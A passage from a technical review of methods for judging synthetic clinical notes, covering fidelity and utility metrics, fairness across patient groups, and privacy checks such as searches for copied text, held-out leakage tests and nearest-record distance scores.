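D is KL divergence and c is a scaling constant, commonly 5. The first coordinate falls if the generator produces kinds of text that are rare in the real collection, and the second falls if it fails to produce kinds that are common in it. MAUVE is the area under the curve, and 1 is the best score. If the three length bins were groups of similar notes instead, λ = 0.5 would give the point (0.94, 0.95), close to the ideal of (1, 1).

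The score depends on the embedding model, the number of groups and the number of texts, so 0.4 in one paper is not necessarily better than 0.3 in another. The groups are also broad, so two notes with different diagnoses can fall into the same one.

### Fidelity results for Term2Note

*Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* presents Term2Note, which generates full-length discharge notes under differential privacy. A number called epsilon sets the strength of the privacy guarantee, and smaller values give stronger protection but require more random noise.

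Term2Note divides a real note into up to six sections and extracts the medical terms from each. More than half of the MIMIC-IV notes the developers examined contained a term found in no other note. The software therefore converts each list into an embedding, adds noise, and uses a language model to turn the result into a new list. A second model, fine-tuned with noise on about 122,000 MIMIC-IV notes, writes the sections in order from the new terms. The software generates four versions of each note and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity.

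The developers took the terms for the evaluation from the 204 held-out notes, so those notes are also a source of the synthetic text, even though the second model never trained on them.

With epsilon at 8 for both the terms and the notes, Term2Note had a length divergence of 0.16 and a MAUVE of 0.37. A simpler generator, fine-tuned at the same epsilon and prompted with diagnosis codes, had a length divergence of 4.51 and a MAUVE of 0.02. Much of Term2Note's advantage came from writing each note section by section. In a version with unprotected terms, generating the whole note in one pass reduced MAUVE from 0.53 to 0.02.

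The close match in length is weaker evidence of fidelity than it seems, because the developers adjusted how readily the model ended each section. They used different settings with and without the privacy constraint, which may be why the length divergence was higher without it (0.68) than with it (0.16).

The content matched less well. Jaccard similarity at epsilon 8 was 0.38 for single terms and 0.13 for pairs of terms. Two samples of real notes would also overlap less on pairs than on single terms, because pairs are rarer. Without a measure of that overlap, it is hard to tell how many clinical relationships the generator lost.

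Which version was best also depended on the metric. When the developers used a general-purpose language model instead of a clinical one to choose among candidate notes, MAUVE fell from 0.53 to 0.38, but the match in length and single terms improved.

### Training on synthetic notes and testing on real ones

A more direct test is to use the synthetic notes for their intended purpose. In a design called "train on synthetic, test on real", evaluators train one model on real notes and another on synthetic notes, then test both on the same held-out real notes. The difference in their scores measures how much less useful the synthetic notes are for that task. The test notes need to be real because a model can learn a generator's quirks and score well on more of its output.

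Many of these studies report F1, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. When there are several diagnoses, micro-F1 uses the total counts across all of them, so common diagnoses dominate. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each diagnosis, so rare diagnoses count as much as common ones.

Term2Note tested whether a model could assign notes to 20 broad groups of diagnosis codes. Micro-F1 was 57.0 out of 100 after training on real notes and 52.3 after training on synthetic notes generated at epsilon 8. The difference is uncertain because each round of the test used only about 163 notes for training and 41 for testing. Synthetic notes also scored higher when generated at epsilon 5 (54.8) than without privacy protection (49.2). Adding noise for privacy should not make notes more useful, so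 much of the variation is probably chance.

The AUC from the same test is less encouraging. Averaged across the groups of diagnoses, it was 0.59 for the model trained on real notes and 0.50, no better than guessing, for the one trained on synthetic notes. Common diagnoses probably account for much of the F1 of 52.3, since a model can often get them right by predicting them for almost everyone.

High fidelity did not reliably mean high utility either. At epsilon 2, the simpler generator's notes had a MAUVE score of only 0.01, compared with 0.31 for Term2Note's, but models trained on the two sets of notes reached similar micro-F1 scores of 51.1 and 51.9.

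Sun and colleagues ran a broader comparison on five collections, three of them about health: sentences from cancer research, patients' online posts about drug side effects, and 620 hospital discharge summaries. They tested two generators, a fine-tuned model and AUG-PE, at epsilons from 0.5 to 4. AUG-PE repeatedly rewrites text from an existing model and keeps the versions closest to the private data, using noisy counts to protect individual records.

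On the discharge summaries, the task was to recognise obesity and related conditions. Models trained on the real summaries had an average F1 of 73.1, while always guessing the most common answer gave 53.2. Models trained on the fine-tuned generator's output reached only 54.9, even with no privacy noise. That is 75% of the real score, but the better comparison is with guessing:

(54.9 − 53.2) / (73.1 − 53.2) = 0.09

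Training on synthetic notes kept only 9% of the benefit of training on real ones. At epsilon 4, the average F1 was 53.2, the same score as guessing, and MAUVE had fallen from 0.42 to 0.02. The generator had only 620 long documents to learn from, so a larger hospital collection might produce better results.

On the patients' posts, the less useful generator had the higher MAUVE score. At epsilon 4, the fine-tuned generator had a MAUVE of 0.42, but models trained on its posts had an F1 of 41.6, no better than guessing (41.8). AUG-PE had a MAUVE of only 0.02, but models trained on its posts had an F1 of 62.1. An example at epsilon 0.5 suggests why. A real patient complained of "almost no libido at all", and the fine-tuned generator's post for the same category was "I have had a few side effects." This has the right length and tone but contains nothing a model could learn from. AUG-PE listed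 specific symptoms, but in a style unlike a social media post.

### Harder tasks and differences between racial groups

In 2024, Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues examined whether easy tasks made synthetic notes look better than they were. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on MIMIC-III notes and prompted it with diagnosis codes to generate synthetic notes. They then trained other models to predict the 3, 5 or 10 most common codes and tested them on real notes. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

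| Notes used for training | 3 codes | 5 codes | 10 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Synthetic, no privacy constraint | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Synthetic, epsilon 8 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Synthetic notes generated at epsilon 8 seemed almost as good as real ones when tested on three diagnosis codes, but they lost 40% of the score when tested on ten. A hospital that tested only the three most common diagnoses would greatly overestimate how useful its synthetic notes were.

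A model can learn to predict codes from keywords even if its training notes are incoherent, so Ramesh and colleagues added a coreference resolution task. In this task, a model identifies the words that refer to the same person or thing. In a note about Marian, it should link "the organist", "she" and "the patient". A model trained on a note that changes her sex halfway through would learn the wrong links.

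Marking these links by hand in every synthetic collection would have taken too long, so the researchers trained a model on real notes marked by people, used it to mark the synthetic notes, and trained a new model on the result. They did the same with real notes so that errors from automatic marking would affect both sides of the comparison. On real test notes, training on the automatically marked real notes gave an F1 of 0.55, while training on synthetic notes gave 0.44, both without privacy noise and at epsilon 8. Since the privacy noise made almost no difference, the main problem was probably poor coherence in the generator's writing. The size of the gap is uncertain because repeated runs with the real notes varied widely.

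The best generator depended on the task. A larger model that was given example notes in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned produced worse notes for predicting ten codes (0.47, against 0.61 for the model fine-tuned without privacy protection). But its notes were better for coreference, with an F1 of 0.59.

An average can also hide that the notes work badly for some patients. Ramesh and colleagues calculated how often each model missed a correct diagnosis code, overall and for each racial or ethnic group. They then added up how far each group's rate was from the overall rate, so a total of zero would mean equal rates. If a model missed 30% of codes overall, 25% in one group and 40% in another, the total would be 0.05 + 0.10, or 0.15.

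The total difference between racial groups was 0.35 after training on real notes, 0.39 after training on synthetic notes made without differential privacy, and 0.53 after training on synthetic notes made with it at epsilon 8. Between men and women, the total never exceeded 0.04. The total may be higher for race partly because there are more groups to compare, but that does not explain the rise from 0.35 to 0.53. Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, which probably makes patterns found in small groups harder to learn. The total does not show which groups fared worst, so a hospital would need to report each group's error rate.

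### Training software to remove identifiers

Two 2026 studies tested synthetic notes as training data for de-identification software, a demanding use because one missed name can expose a patient.

Cornelius and Rinaldi (2026), in *Measuring the gap*, had five language models write short medical texts without source notes and mark the names, dates, addresses or contact details. They used 20,000 texts for each type of identifier to train detection models. On other synthetic texts, the detection models' F1 scores ranged from 0.88 for names to almost 1.00 for addresses and contact details. On real clinical notes, the scores were 0.43 for dates, 0.30 for names, 0.10 for contact details and 0.03 for addresses. The synthetic texts were two or three sentences long, while the real notes averaged about 60 sentences.

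The same study also tested whether fidelity metrics could have predicted the loss. Of 24 measures, Jensen–Shannon divergence between word frequencies had the strongest correlation with the fall in F1, at 0.54. Perplexity reached 0.52 and MMD about 0.5. Even the strongest of these accounts for only about 29% of the variation, so the metrics can help identify poor training material but cannot replace a test on real notes.

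Brundage (2026), in *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification*, measured the share of notes in which de-identification software missed at least one identifier. This measure is more relevant to release than F1, since a note with nine names removed and one left in is still unsafe. When Brundage replaced 95% of the real training notes with synthetic ones, keeping the total number fixed, F1 fell only from 0.847 to 0.820, but the share of notes with a missed identifier rose from 3.64% to 5.45%, or about 68 more of the 3,750 real notes in the test set.

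When Brundage gave every model the same amount of training, the share of unsafe notes was about 3.5% whether or not synthetic notes were added to the real ones. In an experiment without this control, the share fell from 6.32% to 4.02% when synthetic notes were added, but the larger collection also meant more training.

Simple fidelity checks helped explain the failures. The median synthetic note had 36 words, compared with 57 for the median real note. Every synthetic note with an identifier included a person's name, but 24% of real notes with identifiers had only other types, such as dates. About 15% of the real notes with identifiers repeated one, while no synthetic note did. These were veterinary records, so the error rates may not apply to hospitals, but human patients' notes could differ from synthetic ones in the same ways.

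### Matching averages but losing relationships

Researchers usually want to know how variables relate, such as whether more rehabilitation goes with better recovery. A synthetic dataset can match the real distribution of each variable and still misrepresent these relationships. For example, shuffling the lengths of stay among the patients in a table would leave the average and spread unchanged and the KL divergence from the real distribution at zero, but it would remove the link between length of stay and every other variable.

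In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) measured how well synthetic tables, rather than notes, stand in for real ones. They calculated summary statistics, including averages and ranges, for 12 variables from 1,000 Japanese hospital records of hip-fracture patients. They gave three language models these statistics but no patient records or correlations, and asked each to generate 1,000 plausible patients.

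The first column of the table is the average difference in means across nine variables, in standard deviations. The second is the correlation between the amount of rehabilitation and length of stay. The third is R², the share of variation in patients' independence at discharge that a prediction model explained when tested on the real records.

| Data | Difference in means | Correlation | R² on real records |
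|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 0.729 | 0.262 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.164 | 0.407 | 0.167 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.027 | 0.016 | −0.080 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.001 | 0.837 | 0.146 |

Claude's data matched the averages more closely than GPT's but lost almost all of the correlation. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than assuming the average outcome for everyone. When Momosaki and colleagues tested the same kind of model within Claude's synthetic data, its R² was 0.634, so a researcher with no access to the real records would have thought the model worked well.

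Even for a single variable, synthetic data can match the real mean and standard deviation but have a different distribution. Gemini's data did this for independence on admission, where the median was 0 instead of 5. Each model produced only one dataset, so the results don't establish which model is best. A generator trained on patient records might also preserve relationships that these models had to guess. Still, synthetic notes could be misjudged in the same way, because matching the frequency of every medical term would not establish that the right drugs appear with the right diseases.

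### Asking clinicians

Clinicians can catch errors that the metrics miss. Three physicians made 412 comparisons between pairs of notes, choosing the clinically better note each time. The notes were either real or generated by Term2Note or AUG-PE. Term2Note's developers analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source a strength and sets the chance that source A beats source B at a/(a + b), where a and b are their strengths. At epsilon 8, Term2Note had a win rate of 52% to 54%, compared with 12% for AUG-PE.

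Two physicians each reviewed 20 Term2Note notes for clinical faults and found problems that these preferences did not capture. One physician found no problems in 45% of the notes. In other notes, the reviewers found conflicting medications, missing sections and faulty reasoning, and one note called omeprazole, a drug for stomach acid, an antibiotic. A researcher studying antibiotic use would get wrong answers from notes like that, even if they sounded natural.

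Some evaluators ask clinicians to guess which notes a computer wrote. Burn and colleagues showed four physicians 60 discharge notes each, half of them written by their best model, and the physicians were right 51.7% of the time. They recognised only 35% of the computer-written notes. This suggests the style was convincing, but the physicians did not check facts against the records. Quality ratings were inconsistent. Nine physicians scored 150 generated notes, and their agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One clinician's approval is weak evidence, so a hospital should use several reviewers and report how far they agree.

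Researchers can also train a program to tell real notes from synthetic ones. *Privacy-, linguistic-, and information-preserving synthesis of clinical documentation through generative agents* (van Velzen, van der Willigen and colleagues, 2025) included this check in a Dutch pilot based on the records of 13 physiotherapy patients. Accuracy well above 50% means the collections differ in some detectable way. Accuracy near 50% may mean they are alike, but it may only mean the program is weak or has too few notes to learn from.

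### Why fidelity is not evidence of privacy

High fidelity is not evidence of privacy. Source notes released unchanged would get perfect results on all these tests, with a KL divergence and MMD of 0, a MAUVE of 1 and no loss of utility, but they would expose every patient.

A high fidelity score is not proof of a leak. A good generator could learn the general patterns in the source notes and write about invented patients who follow them. Its fidelity scores could be almost as high as those for copied notes, because the metrics measure resemblance, not whether it comes from copying.

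Low fidelity does not prove that a release is safe. The notes that Ramesh and colleagues generated at epsilon 8 were much less useful than real ones for predicting ten codes, but still contained some identifying strings from the source notes. If a broken generator produced 9,999 pages of gibberish and one exact copy of Marian's note, the collection would score very low on fidelity and be useless for research, but it would still expose her.

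## Searching for copied passages and identifiers

Before a release, evaluators can search the synthetic notes for identifiers and passages from the source notes. This can find copied notes that fidelity scores miss. The search takes few resources, requires no access to the generator and produces examples that people can read and judge. The number of matches is harder to interpret because it depends on the search settings and includes coincidences.

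### How the search works

The evaluators scan the source notes with a program that picks out names, dates, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers. They also list every sequence of words within a chosen range of lengths. Amin and colleagues used Google's Cloud Data Loss Prevention scanner and sequences of 11 to 20 words.

Most of these sequences are stock phrases that appear in many patients' notes, so the evaluators keep only the rare ones, usually those found in a single patient's notes. They then count how many of the rare identifiers and sequences also appear in the synthetic notes. Amin and colleagues checked for rarity across the source and held-out records together, so a phrase found in one record of each group did not count as rare.

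Rarity should be counted by patient, not by note, so that a sentence clinicians copied into ten of Marian's notes still counts as unique to her. A limit of one patient can exclude details that linked records share, such as those of a mother and her newborn. Raising the limit to two would keep these details in the search. In Amin and colleagues' data, higher limits left fewer matches to analyse, which made the results less certain.

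A search based on 500 patients will treat many harmless sentences as rare because they appear in only one patient's records, even though they may be common elsewhere.

### How the length threshold changes the count

Marian's note contains the 15-word line "slipped from the organ loft while changing a bulb, fractured left wrist, continues antiretroviral therapy". If the generator copies the whole line, a search for sequences of 11 to 20 words will count it as 15 matches: five of 11 words, four of 12, three of 13, two of 14 and one of 15.

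If the generator writes "replacing" instead of "changing", the longest unbroken runs are six and eight words, and the count falls from 15 to zero, although a reader would learn the same facts about Marian. The count is also zero if the generator copies only the nine words up to "bulb". Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues give "the accident was widely reported in the press" as an example of a phrase that could identify a patient. It has eight words and no identifiers, so neither the scanner nor an 11-word search would detect it.

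A lower threshold would catch these cases but also more text that any competent model could produce. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this effect in OLMo 2, a language model whose training data is public. They gave the model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it completed the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data, and at about 24% of that rate for comparable passages outside it, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictable text. The experiment tested a model's responses to prompts, not released notes, but short matches are probably no more reliable in clinical notes because clinical writing is so formulaic.

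Requiring longer matches reduces the number of coincidental ones but doesn't eliminate them. Ronaghi and colleagues required 30 matching tokens, and 36% of the matched text was still template wording. Since every threshold misses some leaks or admits some coincidences, evaluators should report the number of matches at several lengths. They should also report how many patients the matches concern, because overlapping sequences inflate the match count but not the patient count.

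### How scanner errors change the count

Recall is the share of real identifiers that a scanner finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas, in which people had marked 5,322 identifiers.

| Scanner | Recall | Precision |
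|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules only | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| Pattern rules and spaCy, a general-purpose name detector | 77.3% | 34.4% |
| OpenMed PII, a model trained to find identifiers | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model | 96.0% | 88.3% |

The spaCy combination had low precision because it labelled drugs, diagnoses and body parts as names. Dates made up 72% of the marked identifiers, so a scanner can also score well overall while missing many identifiers of other types. TiDE, a scanner developed at Stanford, found 75.9% of all identifiers but only 47.9% of phone numbers. Palacios and colleagues had switched off its lookup of each patient's known details so that it had the same information as the other scanners.

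Human annotators also miss identifiers. The language models masked 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of these, and all 49 were real identifiers, such as local abbreviations for the hospital.

A scanner's recall on one set of notes is a poor guide to its recall on another. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) cites figures from 0.47 for one established tool to 0.99 for another. Even within one collection, recall can depend on the surrounding words. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* tested scanners on MIMIC-IV discharge summaries in which invented identifiers replaced the removed ones. One trained model found 99.3% of the identifiers whose type was clear from the context, such as a surname after "Dr.", but only 40.7% of names without such a cue. The same study advises against asking a language model to double-check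 its own findings, because this raised precision by 3.3 percentage points but lowered recall by 24.6 points.

These errors affect the leak count. Suppose a synthetic collection contains 100 identifiers copied from the source notes, and the scanner's recall is 76%. If the evaluators scan the source notes and then search the synthetic text for every string the scanner flagged, they will find about 76 of the copies. If they instead scan both collections and compare the lists, the scanner has to recognise each identifier twice, so they will find only about 58 (0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 0.58), assuming the two detections are independent.

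A hospital can avoid much of this loss by taking its patients' names, birth dates and phone numbers from its registration system and searching for them directly. It still needs a scanner for details that appear only in the notes, such as a daughter's name or a neighbour's phone number. An exact search will also miss "3 March 2021" if the generator wrote it as "03/03/21".

### Why a raw count is hard to interpret

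In *SynthTextEval*, Ramesh and colleagues measure leakage as the percentage of distinct identifiers in the training text that reappear in the synthetic text. For European court cases, leakage was 50.3% without differential privacy and 48.5% with it at epsilon 8. For MIMIC-III notes, the figures were 4.8% and 3.8%.

Half of all identifiers appeared in the synthetic text, but the toolkit does not compare that text with held-out cases, so nobody can tell how many would have appeared anyway. Differential privacy barely reduced the percentage, which suggests that many of the matches did not depend on the generator memorizing a particular case. MIMIC-III has no real names left to find, so in their 2024 study Ramesh and colleagues searched for the numbered tags that had replaced the names of people and hospitals. A generator that reproduces a tag may have copied the surrounding text, but the tag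 itself does not identify anyone.

The toolkit also measures how often an identifier reappears with a chosen number of the words around it. This is better evidence of copying than the identifier alone, because "Holt" could easily appear by chance but "Holt slipped from the organ loft" is very unlikely to.

Amin and colleagues describe several ways phantom matches arise. A generator can learn a general pattern, such as the local area code, and then produce a real person's phone number by accident. Only 10,000 phone numbers can share the same first six digits, so if 500 of them belong to patients, one in 20 invented numbers with those digits will match a patient's. The base model may also have been trained on common formats and names, or on a patient's details from the internet, before it received any source notes.

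Word sequences can match for similar reasons. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) examines models that complete a text exactly even though the whole text was not in their training data. Shorter fragments of the text may well have been there, so whether it counts as part of the training data depends on how long a shared sequence the researchers require.

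Evaluators should still look at phantom matches before release, because a synthetic note could harm a real person by giving that person's name and birth date to an invented patient with HIV.

Low counts also need a comparison. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* reports a search of synthetic social-work notes, which are not clinical. Of 210,039 distinct ten-word sequences in the synthetic notes, 13 also appeared in the agency's 63,142 real notes. The researchers made a second collection by prompting the same language model without any real notes, and none of its 10,419 sequences matched. The second collection was too small to show whether using real notes had caused the 13 matches. At the first collection's rate, it would be expected to have only 0.6 matches, and would have none about half the time.

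### Testing whether the source notes caused the matches

Amin and colleagues solve this problem by using their random split and searching for matches with held-out records in the same way as for source records. Each record had a probability p of joining the source group, and p was one half in their experiments. If the output does not depend on which records the generator received, a condition they call zero learning, about half of the matches should be with source records.

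For each record i, let d(i) be the number of its rare identifiers or word sequences that appear in the synthetic text. The test statistic, T, is the sum of d(i) over the source records, and D is the sum over all records, source and held-out. Under zero learning, T should be close to p × D. To allow for chance, the test subtracts a margin, t, from T:

t = √(½ × ln(1/α) × Σ d(i)²)

lower bound = (T − t) / D

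Here α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, which Amin and colleagues set at 5%. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random quantities is likely to differ from its expected value. If the lower bound is above p, they reject the hypothesis of zero learning.

In one experiment, the researchers asked a Gemini model to rewrite LinkedIn job postings and told it not to include identifying details. The scanner still found 121 matches with identifiers that each belonged to only one posting. Of these, 116 came from source records and 5 from held-out records. If the model had learned nothing from the source records, about 60.5 of the matches would have come from them.

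If every matched posting had one match, Σ d(i)² is 121. Since ln(1/0.05) is about 3.00, the margin is √(½ × 3.00 × 121), or about 13.5. The lower bound is (116 − 13.5) / 121, or about 0.85, which is far above 0.5, so the test rejects zero learning. Since the two groups were about the same size, roughly five of the 116 source matches would probably have appeared anyway. The other 111 or so are evidence of leakage.

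The paper reports a slightly lower bound, 0.84, because some postings had more than one match. For example, if 13 postings had two matches and 95 had one, Σ d(i)² would be 147, the margin would be 14.8 and the bound would be 0.84.

Squaring d(i) matters much more when a few records account for most of the matches. In rewritten comments from the *New York Times* website, 1,358 matching word sequences came from source records and only 10 from held-out ones, yet the lower bound was 0.31. The test could not reject zero learning because each record is assigned to a group with all its matches, so if two or three records supply most of the matches, they could all have landed in the source group by chance. A copied passage of 90 words contains 755 overlapping sequences of 11 to 20 words, so a few long passages could produce the entire count. A hospital with such a result should read the matching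 passages, because even one long copied passage would expose a patient.

### Converting the result to epsilon

Under differential privacy with a given epsilon, written ε, the presence of one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Someone who sees the output can therefore multiply the odds that a particular record was in the source group by no more than e^ε. If A is the lower bound from the test, then:

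ε ≥ ln((1 − p) / p) + ln(A / (1 − A))

With an even split, the first term is zero. For the job postings, A is 0.84, so epsilon must be at least ln(0.84/0.16), or about 1.66. A generator with a guarantee of epsilon 1 would be very unlikely to produce this result.

This figure is a minimum based on one kind of match, and the true epsilon could be much higher. Amin and colleagues also use a second test, which counts the records with a match instead of the matches themselves and gives a minimum of 2.3 for the same job postings. A result of zero on either test means that it found no leakage, but doesn't prove that the generator is perfectly private.

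### Results from six datasets

Amin and colleagues tested six datasets, none of them clinical. Besides the job postings and news comments, they used tweets, invented financial documents, and Panorama and Panorama+, two collections about invented people. They had Gemini rewrite each source record once and told it not to reproduce exact sentences or identifying details. For the financial documents and the two Panorama collections, they also fine-tuned a small Gemma model, with and without differential privacy, and generated 100,000 records from each version.

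The table shows some of the results. A lower bound above 0.5 is evidence of leakage.

| Dataset and method | Type of match | Source | Held-out | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job postings, rewritten | Identifiers | 116 | 5 | 0.84 |
| Job postings, rewritten | Word sequences | 4,492 | 3,753 | 0.46 |
| Panorama, rewritten | Identifiers | 37 | 2 | 0.74 |
| Financial documents, rewritten | Identifiers | 17 | 14 | 0.32 |
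| Financial documents, rewritten | Word sequences | 26,602 | 1,676 | 0.79 |
| Financial documents, fine-tuned | Identifiers | 492 | 271 | 0.59 |
| Financial documents, fine-tuned with differential privacy | Identifiers | 15 | 11 | 0.30 |
| Financial documents, fine-tuned with differential privacy | Word sequences | 7,269 | 6,424 | 0.46 |

Telling a model not to copy did not reliably prevent copying. In the rewritten job postings, only the identifier search found significant leakage, while in the rewritten financial documents, only the search for long word sequences did. A hospital that ran just one of these searches could easily have missed the leakage.

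In the fine-tuned financial data, 36% of the identifier matches were with held-out records, but the imbalance was still too large to be chance.

Two of the paper's other fine-tuning results need correction. For word sequences in the fine-tuned financial data, the paper gives a lower bound of 0.827 but lists 11,942 source matches out of 20,491, a share of 0.58. The formula subtracts a margin from the observed share, so the bound cannot be higher than that share. The Panorama word sequences have the same problem, with a bound of 0.654 and an observed share of 0.63. Either the counts or the bounds must be wrong, so these two results are not reliable evidence of how much the fine-tuned models leaked. The identifier results do not have this problem.

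### Finding paraphrases

Amin and colleagues also looked for records that the synthetic text had reproduced in different words. They converted every record to an embedding and selected the 5% that were least similar to their nearest neighbours. They scored each selected record by its similarity to the closest synthetic record, then measured how well the scores separated source records from held-out ones.

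For the news comments, the embedding scores had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.73 for scores based on shared word sequences. In one example, a reader asked whether football's governing body would "void the championships" of clubs owned by drug traffickers. The rewritten comment asked whether it would "revoke the league trophies" and named the same clubs. Someone who knew the original would recognise the rewritten comment immediately, but the two versions share no long sequence of words.

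Embeddings had a higher AUC than word sequences for tweets (0.86 against 0.68), job postings (0.75 against 0.49) and Panorama+ (0.65 against 0.48), but a lower one for the financial documents (0.53 against 0.65) and Panorama (0.52 against 0.73). An embedding summarises a whole record, so it may hardly change when one account number appears in an otherwise new document.

The advantage of embeddings also disappeared with fine-tuning, where their AUC was between 0.50 and 0.53 and never significant. This is probably because a rewrite keeps the story of a single record, whereas a fine-tuned model draws on many. A hospital that rewrites its notes therefore has particular reason to look for paraphrases. The AUC of 0.93 applies only to the most unusual comments, but the most unusual hospital notes often belong to the patients who are easiest to identify.

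### Results with differential privacy

Fine-tuning with differential privacy at epsilon 10 reduced the identifier matches in the financial data from 763 to 26. Of these, 15 came from source records and 11 from held-out ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. None of the lower bounds for the three datasets exceeded 0.5, and no AUC from the word or embedding scores was significant.

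With so few matches, the test could have missed a modest leak. Even if every record had only one match, at least 20 of the 26 matches would have had to come from source records to reject the hypothesis of zero learning, so a split of 18 to 8 would not have been enough. A different method, based on planted canaries, found a weak but significant signal in Panorama+ under differential privacy, with an AUC of 0.56.

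A hospital should not judge synthetic text by the raw count of matching word sequences. The differentially private financial data still contained 13,693 matches with sequences unique to one record, and without the held-out group, an evaluator would probably have concluded that the protection had failed.

### What a clean search shows

Unlike most privacy tests, a text search can cover every released note, so some of its conclusions are certain. It can show that the release contains no sequence of 11 or more words unique to one source patient, and that no registered phone number appears in the format searched for. A hospital should require at least these two results before release, because an exact copy of a distinctive passage is the easiest leak for an outsider to recognise.

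A word search that finds no copied passages could still miss a paraphrase of Marian's accident and her HIV diagnosis. It also does not test whether an attacker could work out that Marian's record was among the source notes. An identifier search can miss names or numbers that its scanner does not detect or its list does not include.

Evaluators also need to know whether anyone removed matches before the search. If developers delete every synthetic note with an 11-word match and repeat the search, it will find none. The deletion removes those copies but leaves any paraphrases. The original count, with its held-out comparison, is better evidence of how the generator behaves, so developers should report it alongside the final count.

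A generator may have memorised source notes even if a search of its output finds no copied text. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, assigned to passages from books in its training data and from similar books outside it. For 50-token passages, probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷ could be evidence of memorisation, because the model assigned even lower ones to the comparison text. A passage this improbable would not appear in a sample of ordinary size. A hospital that has found no copied text in 10,000 synthetic notes therefore needs to search again if it generates more, and needs a different test before it releases the generator.

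## Using distance from real records as a privacy score

A common privacy check measures how far each synthetic record is from the most similar real one. If the distances are large, evaluators conclude the data are private. The check takes little computation, works with any generator and can detect paraphrases that a word search misses. However, the typical distance can be large even when a few patients' records have been copied, and experiments on structured data have found serious leaks in datasets that passed.

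### The main distance measures

The distance to closest record (DCR) is the distance d from a synthetic record s to the nearest source record r:

DCR(s) = smallest d(s, r) over all source records r

For tables, d usually combines the differences between numbers with a count of the categories that differ. For notes, it is often the cosine distance between embeddings, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and it equals 1 when their directions are identical.

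The nearest-neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) divides a synthetic record's distance to the nearest source record by its distance to the second nearest. Suppose a synthetic note is 0.10 from the note of a patient called Marian Holt and 0.50 from the next nearest note. The ratio is 0.2, which suggests that the synthetic note resembles hers in particular. A routine note at distances of 0.10 and 0.11 has a ratio of 0.91 because it resembles several patients' notes about equally. The measure can fail if clinicians copied text between Marian's notes, because both neighbours may then be hers and the ratio will be close to 1. Evaluators can avoid this by taking the second neighbour from a different patient.

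Nearest-neighbour adversarial accuracy (AA) measures how well the real and synthetic records mix. For equal numbers of each, it is:

AA = ½ × (A + B)

Nearest-neighbour adversarial accuracy (AA) is the average of two shares. The first is the share of real records that are closer to another real record than to any synthetic one. The second is the share of synthetic records that are closer to another synthetic record than to any real one. AA is about 0.5 if the two sets mix well, 0 if every synthetic record is a copy of a real one, and 1 if the sets are completely separate. Evaluators calculate AA for the source records and again for held-out records, then subtract the source value from the held-out value to get the "privacy loss". If AA is 0.35 for source records and 0.50 for held-out ones, the privacy loss is 0.15. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025)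 explains that a badly overfitted generator has a loss near 0.5.

Evaluators of text also treat low scores on the fidelity metrics ROUGE, BLEU or cosine similarity as a sign of privacy. Among the studies reviewed by Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues, the one that used BLEU this way also used cosine similarity. Others counted the changes needed to turn one sentence into another.

### Two recent clinical examples

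Iglesias, Bello-Orgaz and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity, Diversity, and Privacy*, used a distance score to judge whether synthetic psychiatric reports were private. They drew on 25,803 short reports from an emergency clinic in Madrid. For each of 94 diagnosis codes, they showed a language model ten real reports and asked for ten new ones. They counted a synthetic report as plagiarised if its cosine distance from the nearest real report was below 0.05.

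| Model | Average distance | Plagiarised | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.186 | 6.0% | 0.068 |
| OpenBioLLM-Llama3 | 0.203 | 10.0% | 0.059 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.232 | 2.3% | 0.057 |

Because the average distances were well above 0.05, Iglesias and colleagues concluded that all three models preserved patient privacy. But with ten reports per code, about 56, 94 and 22 of the models' reports met their own definition of plagiarism. The average was also misleading for comparing two of the models, because OpenBioLLM's reports were farther from the real ones than DeepSeek's on average, yet more of them were near-copies.

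Some of these near-copies could be coincidental, because the real reports averaged only 48 characters and different patients may have had almost identical ones. A comparison with real reports that never appeared in a prompt would have helped to settle this, but the study did not include one.

The study also lists ROUGE under fidelity but marks lower scores as better, treating them as a sign of novelty. Scores would be low on average even if a few reports were exact copies, because short reports on varied subjects have little wording in common.

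A threshold of 0.05 may also be too low to catch paraphrases. Nemecek and colleagues used the same embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to check that their paraphrased medical questions and answers kept the original meaning. The average similarities were between 0.93 and 0.95, or distances of 0.05 to 0.07. A typical paraphrase of this kind would not count as plagiarism by the Madrid study's definition. The comparison is approximate because the Madrid reports were in Spanish.

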